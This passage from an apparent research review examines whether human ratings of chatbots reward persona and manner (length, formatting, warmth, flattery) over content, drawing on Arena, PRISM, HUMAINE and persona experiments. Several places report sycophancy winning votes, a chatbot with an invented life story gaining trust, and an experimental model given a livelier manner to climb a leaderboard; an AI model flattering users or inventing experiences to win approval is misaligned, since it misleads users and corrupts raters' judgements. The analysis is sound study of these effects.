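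Kindness justifies a higher rating only on qualities it is relevant to. If the kind answer misstated her right to paid leave, its tone would be no reason to mark it as accurate. Its tone would not justify an invented bereavement either. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot with an invented past on people with worries about work. Its fictional life story included the same worry as the user's and how the character had overcome it. Among the 170 people in the final analysis, those who talked to this persona reported more rapport than those who talked to a chatbot with no persona, and they found the conversation more relevant to them.

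These users had chosen their persona from five candidates, so the choice may have contributed to the effect. The character's story also included ways of coping, which are content. But if users trusted the advice more because they thought it came from experience, their reason was bad, since nobody had the experience; condolences don't depend on a false claim like that.

### Is a rating a form of influence?

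Kelman measured opinions rather than ratings, and one might object that his theory and Raven's don't apply to raters. Nobody asks raters to obey the model. They judge it, so if anyone has power here, it seems to be the rater.

A persona can raise a score by changing what a rater believes or by making the rater more lenient without changing that belief. Suppose a charming model states, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One rater believes the claim because she identifies with the character, and gives the answer full marks for accuracy. Her rating reflects the kind of opinion change that Kelman studied. Another rater knows the claim is false but gives the answer four out of five because he is fond of the character.

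Whether the persona influenced the second rater depends on what he was asked. If he was asked which model he would rather talk to, he reported his taste, and the persona influenced him only in the trivial sense that it was what he was judging. If he was asked how accurate the answer was, his feelings about the character changed his judgement of something else. This fits a broad notion of social power, which covers effects on attitudes and behaviour as well as beliefs. Many rating tasks ask only which answer is "better", so the same vote could be an honest report of taste or a distorted judgement of quality.

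In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) measured both routes. They asked 56 students to rank twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchange information about each item with a computer, and then rank the items again. The computer's ranking always differed from the student's first ranking by the same amount, and it gave every student the same information. The experimenters told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that their work would be judged alone. Separately, they told half the students that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team".

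Students who shared an evaluation with the computer moved their rankings closer to its suggestions. They also rated its information as more relevant, helpful and insightful, although everyone received the same information. The experiment does not show whether the perceived relationship with the computer raised these ratings directly or raised them by leading students to agree with it.

It also doesn't show that the students identified with the computer. They felt more similar to it and more like its teammates, but they also had a stake in its performance. Someone who will get the same mark as a partner has reason to hope the partner is good, and that hope may lead them to see quality. The team label, which implied group membership without adding a stake, had no detectable effect.

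### Can people identify with a machine?

A more basic objection is that identification requires a person to identify with, and a language model may not be one. The usual reply is that referent power depends only on how the target sees the agent, so raters should be able to identify with a persona as they can with a fictional character.

Sahandi and Banks's *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for this reply. They analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used text-based AI for social purposes. About three quarters had named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT as their companion. Participants saw seven pairs of circles, ranging from barely connected to almost completely overlapping, and chose the pair that best represented them and the AI. The average was 3.46 out of 7. It was 5.69 in the closest group, about 6.5% of the sample, and everyone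 in the most detached group chose the lowest option.

The same participants were doubtful that the AI could feel anything. Even the closest group averaged 3.94 out of 7, just below the midpoint, on questions about its capacity for feelings and consciousness. People can therefore feel that an AI is part of who they are without being convinced that it has an inner life.

These people had already chosen to use AI socially, so the figures probably overstate how close an ordinary rater feels to a model. The circles also measure closeness, which need not involve emulation or a role. The closest group endorsed the AI's usefulness as a reason for talking to it more strongly than any other group did, averaging 6.95 out of 7. If such users rated its answers highly, we could not tell from their closeness alone whether they were being loyal or found the AI useful.

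A small experiment separated resemblance from the wish to emulate. Ashrafi, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of external characteristics of a virtual human being*, had 22 people design one animated character that looked like them and another that did not. Overall identification on a five-point scale averaged 2.54 with the lookalike and 1.38 with the other character. But the wish to be like the lookalike averaged 1.8, and it fell to 1.5 after the character had recited the participant's own negative beliefs. These low figures are not surprising, since people have little reason to aspire to be like a copy of themselves, but they show that people can recognise themselves in an artificial character without wanting to emulate it.

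Experiments on whether people treat computers as social partners have produced mixed results. In *Persuasive computing*, Xu and Lombard (2017) found that sharing a colour with several computer agents led people to identify with them as a group, which made them conform more, whereas the blue team label of 1996 had no effect with a single computer. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one experiment in which people did not conform to a group of robots and another, with a different set-up, in which they did. In *More Isn't Always Better*, making AI advisers more human-like did not create enough pressure to conform to reliably affect the accuracy of people's decisions.

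One of the best-known early findings has also failed to replicate. In a 1994 study, people's evaluations of a computer scored 5.6 out of 10 when that computer asked for them and 4.5 when an identical computer in another room asked. The study had only about ten people in each condition. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 participants and found a score of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to machines only while the technology is new.

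This is less damaging to referent power than it may seem, because politeness that depends on which computer is asking looks more like compliance than identification. The computer in the experiment also didn't call itself "I" or express emotions, unlike most current assistants. But the failure counts against the assumption that people automatically treat any machine that talks to them as a person.

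The reply that perception is enough works best for modelling. A rater can want to write like a witty assistant without believing anything about its mind, just as a child can want to be like a cartoon hero. The reply works less well for reciprocal roles, in which people try to meet the other party's expectations. A user who thinks the assistant expects nothing of him has no expectations to meet, unless he can treat it as a partner anyway, as people do when they play a game. Sahandi and Banks asked participants whether the AI could feel, but not whether it could plan or intend anything, so participants may have doubted its feelings and still believed that it wanted something from them.

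## How far ratings follow manner rather than content

Identification can explain why raters favour a model's persona only if they do favour it, independently of the content of its answers. Several research groups have looked for effects of manner in large collections of ratings. They measured features such as length, bullet points or a cheerful tone, rather than the persona those features may together convey. Most also used existing votes between pairs of answers that differed in many ways at once.

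### Which traits go with winning

Findeis and colleagues tested 40 traits on 10,000 English-language comparisons from Arena, dating from June to August 2024. For each pair of answers and each trait, an AI model decided which answer showed more of the trait, or that the trait didn't separate them. The researchers then checked how often the visitor had voted for the answer with more of it. They express the result as a strength:

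strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of comparisons in which the AI model picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance. Guessing would match the visitor's vote half the time, so κ here is twice the agreement rate minus one. It is 1 if the friendlier answer always wins, 0 if it wins half the time and −1 if it always loses.

| Trait | Relevance | κ | Strength | How often the answer with more of it won |
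|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 62% |
| Verbosity | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 58% |
| Factual correctness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 68% |
| Confident statements | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 62% |
| Enthusiastic tone | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Friendlier tone | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 53% |

The last column follows from κ and leaves out ties. A strength of 0.17 means roughly that the better-formatted answer won 17 more times than it lost per 100 comparisons.

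Formatting has the highest strength because answers often differ in it. Visitors cared more about correctness when answers differed in it, choosing the more correct answer more often than they chose the better formatted one when formatting differed. But answers differed in correctness in fewer than a third of comparisons, so a reward model trained on these votes would be trained on many more pairs that differ in formatting.

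Friendliness made little difference on Arena but mattered much more in MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same pairs of answers. When two answers in MultiPref differed in friendliness, the friendlier one won about 71% of the time. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations mostly about values and controversial topics, it won about 62% of the time. No single figure for the effect of a friendly persona will therefore hold across different raters and prompts.

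In MultiPref, the strength of verbosity was 0.37 among non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 among experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, non-experts are partly using length as a substitute for knowledge they lack.

These figures are correlations, and the traits overlap. Answers that the AI model marked as more correct also tended to be longer, better formatted and more confident. Correctness was also the hardest of these traits to measure. When two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons themselves, the model agreed with them 95% of the time about which answer was longer, but only 64% of the time about which was more correct. If the model's errors were random, they would make correctness look less important to voters than it is. But if the model mistook good formatting for accuracy, some of the apparent reward for correctness is a reward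 for formatting.

### Holding accuracy fixed

Fradkin and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. They had an AI model score the accuracy of every answer in their Arena sample from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style, length and tone. They then estimated how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning while the others stay the same.

Accuracy had the largest effect. For a user with average tastes, an answer that scores 7 for accuracy beats one that scores 3 in 73% of choices. But a perfect answer beats one that scores 7 only 57% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 60% of the time. Users seem to care less about the gap between a good answer and a perfect one than about a large difference in length.

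A standard deviation in length is large here. A tenth of the answers had fewer than about 81 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, and a tenth had more than about 1,700. If lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an answer one standard deviation longer is about three times as long. It could easily contain something useful that the shorter answer lacks, even if every claim in both is true. The accuracy score would not reflect this, because the judge was looking for errors rather than how much useful information an answer contained.

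Features closer to persona had little effect on average. A positive tone raised the chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, emoji raised it to about 52.5%, and tentative hedging lowered it to about 47.5%. Users disagreed about emoji, which 46% of them dislike, but their tastes for a positive tone hardly seemed to differ. If many users identified with particular personas, we might expect tastes for tone to vary more, with some users drawn to warm models and others to dry ones. However, Fradkin and colleagues found in simulations that their method can wrongly estimate small differences between users as near zero.

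They also gave each model its own term for any popularity that accuracy and style left unexplained. A likeable character that their thirteen style features missed would raise this term, and so would an ability to understand what people are really asking. Models with better benchmark scores had higher terms, which suggests that ability explains part of them, but it's impossible to tell from the votes how much of the rest comes from persona.

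The accuracy scores also have limits. A second AI judge put answers in the same broad band of accuracy as the first 81% of the time, but the two often disagreed about middling answers. The estimates imply that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, though some of these users may have disagreed with the judge because it was wrong.

### Arena's corrections for style

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to remove the effect of style from Chatbot Arena's ranking and asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, first posted their answer, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, in August 2024.

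Li and colleagues took the Bradley-Terry formula behind the usual ranking and added terms for differences in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, either length in tokens or the number of headers, bold passages or lists. Each γ is the weight that best fits the votes. The researchers divide the difference in length by the answers' combined length, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33.

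Suppose two models, A and B, give equally good answers, but A's are longer and voters prefer long answers. The usual formula gives A a higher strength because A wins more often. The new formula can attribute those extra wins to length and give both models the same strength.

Length had much more effect than any formatting feature. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. But Li and colleagues warn that length may correlate with quality. An answer that works through a hard problem step by step is longer than one that guesses, and also more likely to be right. Correcting for length then removes credit that the model earned through content. They hoped to run randomised trials to settle the matter.

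In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. An AI model sorted each chatbot's side of the conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative.

Even very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of comparisons. Arena suggests that this happened when users asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Such votes reward a harsh tone, but only because the tone was part of the task the user set.

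Arena's 64% for very positive answers is much higher than the 51% that Fradkin and colleagues estimated for a positive tone. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Arena's figure compares an extremely cheerful tone with a neutral one. Arena's figure is also a raw win rate, so it includes any advantage that very cheerful answers may have had from being longer or coming from better models. Fradkin and colleagues controlled for such differences, so their lower figure suggests that cheerfulness itself explains only part of why cheerful answers win.

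Correcting for tone and emoji as well as formatting lowered the rank of Grok-3 and of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. Findeis and colleagues compared the experimental Maverick with the version Meta released to the public. On the same prompts, the experimental version's answers were almost always longer, more enthusiastic and more engaging, and they used "I", "we" and "you" more. A model competing on Arena can evidently have a much livelier manner than its public counterpart. The experimental Maverick's fall in rank suggests that its manner had helped it, but Arena cautions that positive answers may also be better answers, as Li and colleagues caution about longer ones.

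### Why longer answers seem better informed

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked more closely at what people think they are rewarding. They analysed the PRISM data, in which 1,396 crowdworkers rated 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. Participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

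The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for qualities in the survey. For example, they used an answer's similarity in meaning to the prompt to approximate helpfulness and relevance. The other five were not in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI".

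Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. Relevance to the prompt raised the rating by 3.69 points, lists and headings raised it by 1.93, and refusals and disclaimers lowered it by 2.14. Model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five other features instead raised it to 23.1%.

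So the features nobody had asked about tracked ratings at least as strongly as the stand-ins for qualities people said they wanted. This doesn't mean people care more about length than facts, because the stand-in for factuality counted numbers and capitalised words, which a wrong answer can also be full of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent check of whether answers were factually correct.

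After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening answer on the qualities from the survey. They tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but how many numbers and capitalised words an answer contained made almost no difference to that impression. Answers with lists and headings seemed more helpful.

A reader who can't check a claim has to judge its quality by what they can see, and a detailed explanation may look like the work of someone who knows the subject. In that case, length gives the model expert power. Length may also be a good reason for a higher rating, because the median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, and a few more sentences could add a lot.

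In their written feedback, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Participants who asked for brevity in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. For them, the effect of length was a preference they could describe, and no hidden influence from a persona is needed to explain it.

The later turns of the conversations test this more directly, because participants there compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still received higher ratings, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. Two answers from one model usually have much the same character, so attachment to that character can hardly explain why people preferred the longer one.

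Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an effect of length, which has even less to do with persona. The company, which supplies training data to AI developers, interrupts users of its own chat application and asks them to compare a reply from their current model with one from another model. It hides both models' names until the user has chosen. Replies that were 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, while those that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

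Slower replies also did better, even after accounting for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but admits that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. If the suggestion is right, people gave credit for apparent effort before reading the reply, which resembles expert power more than identification.

### One impression behind several ratings

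In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked people to rate manner and performance separately. They work at Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited raters are better than anonymous volunteers. Their study, HUMAINE, recruited British and American participants from different age, ethnic and political groups and paid them £9 an hour.

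Each participant chats with two anonymous models side by side, on any topic, for at least three turns. Both models receive the same messages. The participant then says which model was better at the task, which had the better communication style, which conversation flowed better and which model was more trustworthy, and finally picks an overall winner. Ties are allowed.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers about 50,000 decisive votes on 51 models, up to June 2026. In a factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that make several ratings rise and fall together, a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings. If the ratings had been unrelated, one factor would have explained about a fifth. Prolific concludes that participants mostly record one general sense of which model they preferred.

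A halo effect is the tendency of one overall impression to influence ratings of separate qualities. Suppose a participant enjoys a model's dry humour. When the questionnaire asks which model reasoned better, she names the funny one, although she paid little attention to the reasoning. She doesn't need to identify with the model for its manner to raise its score for content, because a pleasant impression is enough.

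A common factor does not by itself show a halo. A model that understands a question well will often reason better and keep the conversation flowing better, so accurate ratings of these qualities would also rise and fall together. To demonstrate a halo, researchers would have to change a model's manner, keep its reasoning the same and see whether ratings of the reasoning changed.

Participants also didn't simply repeat their overall verdict when rating separate qualities. According to Petrova and colleagues, 65% of the comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% of the overall verdicts. Prolific found that in about 17% of decisive votes, at least one of the separate ratings went against the overall choice. Some people chose the friendlier model even when it had accomplished less. They seem to have noticed the difference and preferred the friendlier manner anyway,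 rather than overrating the model's work because of it (a halo effect).

### Substance, flattery and engagement

Prolific also had an AI model score the conversations on sycophancy and on substance, meaning how far the model being rated achieved what the user wanted. It reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by 1.28. If the models are otherwise evenly matched, the one with the advantage then wins about 56% of the time instead of 50%.

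That figure for substance accounts for each model's overall strength. For sycophancy, the odds ratio is 1.12, which gives about 53%, so flattery helps, but less than achieving the user's goal does.

Without the adjustment for model strength, the odds ratio for sycophancy is 1.33, or about a 57% chance of winning. Prolific attributes most of the excess to weak models that happen to flatter. This is puzzling, because weak models usually lose, so their flattery should make sycophancy look less successful. Whatever the reason, a developer who trained on the unadjusted votes would overestimate how much people like being flattered.

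The comparison between 56% and 53% also understates the role of manner. The AI judge's scores for how engaging each model was had an odds ratio of 1.31, slightly higher than substance. After accounting for substance, the odds ratio for engagement was still 1.23, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Prolific counts engagement as part of real quality, but a model can be engaging largely because of how it addresses the user, which is as much manner as content.

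Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply. The AI judge gave their answers top marks for helpfulness and completeness, but the models finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific describes them as careful and clinical, and thinks people prefer replies that feel alive. One participant praised a model as "more like a person", and another wrote that a reply "brought me to tears".

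Such comments show that people can respond strongly to a persona within a few turns, but not what that response consists of. Someone moved to tears may feel understood or admire the writing without identifying with the persona.

### Why length wins on Arena but not in HUMAINE

In HUMAINE, verbosity has an odds ratio of 0.96, meaning the wordier model has about a 49% chance of winning. This seems to contradict the Arena results, where length was the most important style feature. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

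The studies may not have measured the same thing. Li, Fradkin and their colleagues counted tokens, whereas Prolific used an AI judge to score surface features. A judge asked about verbosity may look for padding. If a long answer about back pain covers four useful exercises and beats a short one that covers two, an analysis based on token counts would attribute the win to length. Prolific would attribute it to completeness, and says that answers which are long because they are complete do win.

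The participants also read different amounts. An Arena visitor can vote after one reply from each model. The median HUMAINE conversation had six turns, so participants had twelve replies to read. A reader may find a long reply generous at first but be tired of the length by the sixth turn. HUMAINE participants complained of "walls of text" even about models they chose. The results from Scale AI fit this explanation. Its users were mid-conversation but compared only one new reply from each model, and longer replies won.

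Differences between the raters probably matter less. Arena's raters are volunteers and HUMAINE's are paid members of the public, but PRISM's paid crowdworkers also favoured longer answers. The models may matter more, since adding a paragraph to a 57-word answer from 2023 is likely to help, while many of the newer models in HUMAINE already write at length.

None of these studies varied one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so we can't say how much each contributes. But the disagreement is evidence against a general human preference for long answers. People seem to reward length when it looks like extra information, but not when it becomes a burden.

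### Explanations that do not need identification

Manner is clearly associated with higher ratings. When two answers differ substantially in content, content usually affects ratings more than manner does, though engagement in HUMAINE and length among fairly accurate answers on Arena are exceptions. All of this could happen without raters identifying with any model.

One reason is fluency, or how easily people take something in. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that easy-to-read messages make a better impression, whatever their substance. Clear headings and short lists could raise ratings in this way. Suppose two answers give the same steps for resetting a router, one in a numbered list and the other in a dense paragraph. A reader who prefers the list may wrongly think its author understands routers better. She may also prefer it because it is easier to follow while she resets the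 router, which is a good reason to rate it higher. In either case, she is responding to the layout rather than to the model's persona.

Raters can also reward flattery and agreement without feeling any attachment to the model. When two answers differed in how far they went along with a user's factual mistake, the more agreeable one won about 65% of comparisons in the Arena data of Findeis and colleagues but lost about 68% in MultiPref. Such cases made up only 5% of comparisons in Arena and 2% in MultiPref. The results probably differed because Arena's visitors were defending their own beliefs, while MultiPref's annotators were judging answers to prompts from earlier datasets and had little reason to reward agreement with somebody else's mistake. If so, the ratings depended on whose belief the model endorsed rather than on how raters felt about the model.

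None of these datasets measures identification. The researchers didn't ask raters how they saw themselves in relation to a model, and they didn't test Kelman's prediction about salience.

Raters were also unlikely to form a reciprocal relationship with a model, since most compared anonymous models they had only just encountered. Modelling oneself on an AI takes less time, but a single vote doesn't show whether a rater did this or simply enjoyed the response.

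Prolific could predict only about 66% of decisive votes from the conversations, even after trying several kinds of model and adding information about the raters. Identification could explain some of the rest, as could how well an answer fit the rater's situation. Some of it may be chance, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons again to find out how often they change their minds.

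## Experiments that change the persona or the named source

Experiments can show how people would have rated the same answer from a different character, which votes on a comparison site cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, so any difference between the groups comes from either the version or chance. Identification explains persona effects only if changing the persona changes people's judgements, and does so because they identify with the persona. Several recent experiments test whether judgements change, but they hardly measure identification.

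### Friendlier versions of the same argument

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 British adults a planning problem about Harborview, a city the researchers invented so that nobody would arrive with an opinion about it. Harborview expects worse floods and is considering an automatic barrier system. Experts have listed the risks and want money set aside to cover them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

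Every version of the assistant drew on the same prewritten counterarguments and followed the same template. The warm version also greeted participants, praised their questions and used emoji. The tailored version explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a neutral one did neither. The researchers measured persuasion by how far confidence in the experts fell, in points on the 100-point scale:

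| | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The neutral, untailored assistant persuaded people most. Adding warmth alone reduced the shift by 7.7 points, with a wide margin of error from about 1 to 14 points. Among the tailored assistants, the warm one did better by 4 points, but that gap could be chance. Averaged across tailored and untailored assistants, warmth made no clear difference, so the experiment supports neither the idea that friendliness generally puts people off nor the idea that a likeable character makes the same case more convincing.

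Yazan and colleagues suggest that emoji and praise may have made the assistant seem less competent on a serious question, or too eager to persuade, but they did not test either explanation. The warm answers were also easier to read, and once they accounted for readability, warmth alone no longer had a reliable effect. Some of the apparent reaction to a persona could therefore be a reaction to simpler sentences.

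Trust did not explain the effect. The researchers asked whether the assistant seemed honest and unbiased and, separately, whether participants felt comfortable relying on it. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed the answers to these questions. Participants who thought the assistant honest and unbiased moved further from the experts. Among those who rated it equally on honesty and bias, participants who felt more comfortable relying on it moved less. We would expect the opposite if a bond with the assistant had persuaded them. However, comfort is only loosely related to identification, which the study did not measure. The trust questions also came after the decision, so being persuaded may have affected participants' trust.

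The assistant's manner had little effect on the participants' decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and the share was between 54% and 60% for all four versions. Even an assistant with no particular charm turned most of them against the experts.

Oleksa (2026) refers to Kelman's theory by name in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University. Oleksa tested whether parasocial cues, the signals of intimacy that television presenters use with their audiences, make people follow a chatbot's advice. One chatbot was warm. Another spoke of the problem as something "we" were working through together, which Oleksa expected to produce identification through a shared situation. The control chatbot wrote formally and avoided "you".

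The 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas on a scale from 0 to 100. In one, a junior accountant discovers that her boss, who is also her mentor, is misreporting expenses, and participants decide how strongly she should lean towards reporting it. The chatbot then recommended a position roughly 15 to 20 points away from the participant's own and argued for it. Oleksa measured how far people moved:

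weight of advice = (first answer − revised answer) / (first answer − advice)

Someone who starts at 40, hears a recommendation of 60 and ends at 50 has a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.26 with the warm chatbot, 0.19 with the formal one and 0.14 with the one that said "we". With about 36 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The manipulation also failed. Participants rated the warm chatbot 4.0 out of 7 for warmth and the formal one 4.4, and they felt no more "in it together" with the chatbot that said "we" than with the others, although it used the word about twice in every hundred words. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues did notice the difference in warmth, perhaps because emoji and praise are more noticeable than sympathetic phrasing. Oleksa asked about warmth only after all four dilemmas, when the impression may have faded.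 We therefore can't tell from the thesis whether people take more or less advice from a chatbot when they see it as warm or feel they share a situation with it.

Among participants who were unsure of their first answer, the warm chatbot had more influence than the formal one, with weights of 0.28 and 0.11. Oleksa found this difference after making about sixteen comparisons between groups, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for that number. The effect is still plausible enough to test in another study, since people who are already sure discount any adviser.

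Oleksa's data don't show whether participants who moved towards the advice had internalized it. Oleksa concludes that they probably had, because the chatbot's manner made no difference. But participants who were humouring the chatbot, or who were persuaded only for the length of the conversation, would have moved the slider in the same way. To distinguish these cases, Oleksa would have had to ask again when participants no longer had the chatbot in mind.

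In a pilot with twelve people, the chatbot refused to change its recommendation, and participants moved away from that recommendation in about 27% of trials. One explained, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too". Oleksa then let the chatbot concede up to five points when someone raised a new consideration. The pilot had no comparison group, but the comments suggest that an irritating character can reduce an adviser's influence even if a pleasant one adds little.

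An assistant's arguments seem to matter much more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on AI persuasion. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies and found that telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to moral values. In another, Lin and colleagues told a model to argue without facts, and its influence fell by more than half. Manner still had some effect. Metzger and colleagues found that people trusted an assistant less, and were less persuaded by it, when it used hesitations and disclaimers than when it used an authoritative style. But an authoritative style presumably works by suggesting knowledge, which makes it a source of expert power.

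### Warmth and competence varied together

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, came closer to measuring identification. Their analysis covers 115 people, 58 of whom talked to a chatbot that varied in warmth and competence. Each trait had a minimal, a medium and a maximal level, and every participant rated all nine combinations on seven-point scales. One question asked how similar the chatbot was to the participant. Another used pairs of overlapping circles, like those Sahandi and Banks used to measure people's closeness to their AI companions.

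The table gives the average change in each rating when a trait rose from its minimal to its maximal level.

| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no clear effect |
| Similarity to the participant | +1.03 | +0.77 |
| Closeness (circles) | +0.76 | +0.41 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed and how close people felt to it, but competence also made people see the chatbot as more like themselves. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so a moderately warm chatbot gets most of the benefit of warmth.

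However, these are not effects of persona alone. The researchers gave the model a definition of competence that mentioned intelligence and skill, then told it to express a given level of the trait without specifying how. A chatbot playing a minimally competent biologist is likely to explain photosynthesis badly or incompletely. If so, people who trusted it less were responding to worse content. Similarly, the instructions defined warmth partly through trustworthiness and sincerity, so the model may have become more candid as well as friendlier. Unlike Yazan and colleagues, the researchers did not hold the chatbot's claims fixed.

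The closeness results are still useful because closeness sometimes changed when trust did not. The other 57 participants talked to a chatbot that varied in empathy. When it appeared to share their feelings more, they rated it about a third of a point more similar to themselves and felt slightly closer to it, but they did not trust it more or find it more useful. Trust rose when the chatbot seemed to understand their point of view, which partly depends on understanding the question.

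In the warmth and competence group, the choice of topic also affected closeness but had no detectable effect on trust. People who discussed relationships or healthy living felt closer to the chatbot than those who discussed biology or history, averaging 2.5 against 1.7 on the circles. If closeness were an important cause of trust, we would expect trust to rise with it in both cases. But the increases in closeness were small, and any resulting effect on trust might have been too small for a study of this size to detect. Kadambi and colleagues report the effect of each trait on each rating separately, so we don't know whether the people who felt closest were also the most trusting.

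Even the higher of those two averages is near the bottom of the scale, so people evidently don't feel after a few exchanges that a chatbot is part of who they are. Kadambi and colleagues did not ask whether anyone wanted to resemble the chatbot.

### Giving users an assistant like themselves

People tend to like others who resemble them, and seeing yourself in someone is one way to begin identifying with them. If users rated the same work higher when it came from an assistant with their own personality, identification would be a plausible explanation.

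Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested the effects of an assistant resembling its user in personality and in opinion. They measured the extroversion of 1,000 participants and their opinion on a topic, such as whether space exploration is a good investment. Each participant then discussed that topic for three to five minutes with an assistant that was either extroverted or introverted, and either for or against the proposition. Afterwards, participants rated the assistant's competence, warmth, trustworthiness and persuasiveness, and their own satisfaction.

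Ratings improved consistently when the assistant shared the user's opinion, but sharing the user's personality had little or no effect. Introverts found the introverted assistant less trustworthy and less competent, while extroverts and introverts reacted alike to the extroverted one.

The effect of opinions resembles a 1976 experiment in which students trusted a salesman more when his attitudes matched theirs. But it is poor evidence of a persona effect, because an assistant's arguments change with the side it takes, and people tend to find arguments better when they already accept the conclusion. The researchers did not measure identification, so we can't tell from the ratings whether some participants also felt a bond with an assistant that agreed with them.

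Matching personalities is the better test of persona because it changes the manner of the conversation but not the assistant's position. It had almost no effect, which counts against the idea that people identify with an assistant because it resembles them and then rate it highly. The result counts less against emulation. In Kelman's account of modelling, people identify with someone who has what they lack, so an introvert who wishes she were more outgoing might look up to an extroverted assistant and see nothing to aspire to in one like herself. The introverts' ratings would fit this account, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that a reserved assistant is dull to talk to.

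A much smaller study suggests the opposite. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026) had 26 people, mostly young men in computing, plan a trip to Turkey, choose a smartphone and check claims about a detox diet, using a different assistant for each task. "Titan" was extraverted, "Europa" conscientious and "Neptune" neutral, and all three ran on the same model. The researchers worked out whether each participant was relatively more extraverted or more conscientious, and compared this with their ratings of Titan and Europa.

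The more extraverted participants were, the more they favoured Titan over Europa on trust and willingness to delegate, a pattern that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The overall rating leaned the same way, but that result would arise by chance about 10% of the time. As a test of identification, the study has several weaknesses besides its size. Participants chatted freely, so the assistants gave them different information. Titan's replies averaged 146 words and Europa's 90, so extraverted participants may simply have liked a chattier assistant. Abukar and colleagues also did not ask how participants saw themselves in relation to the assistants.

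The most trusted manner also depended on the task. Titan earned the most trust for the trip, Neptune for the phone and Europa for the diet. Each average comes from only eight or nine people, but their comments make the pattern believable. One participant who used Titan to choose a phone "expected more technical dialogue, less emotions", while another praised its follow-up questions about the trip. These users seem to have wanted a manner that suited the task, whereas a person who identified with a character should still favour it when the task changes.

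After the researchers revealed which personality they had given each assistant, participants said this hardly changed their preferences. They liked the idea of choosing an assistant's style themselves.

### One comment under five labels

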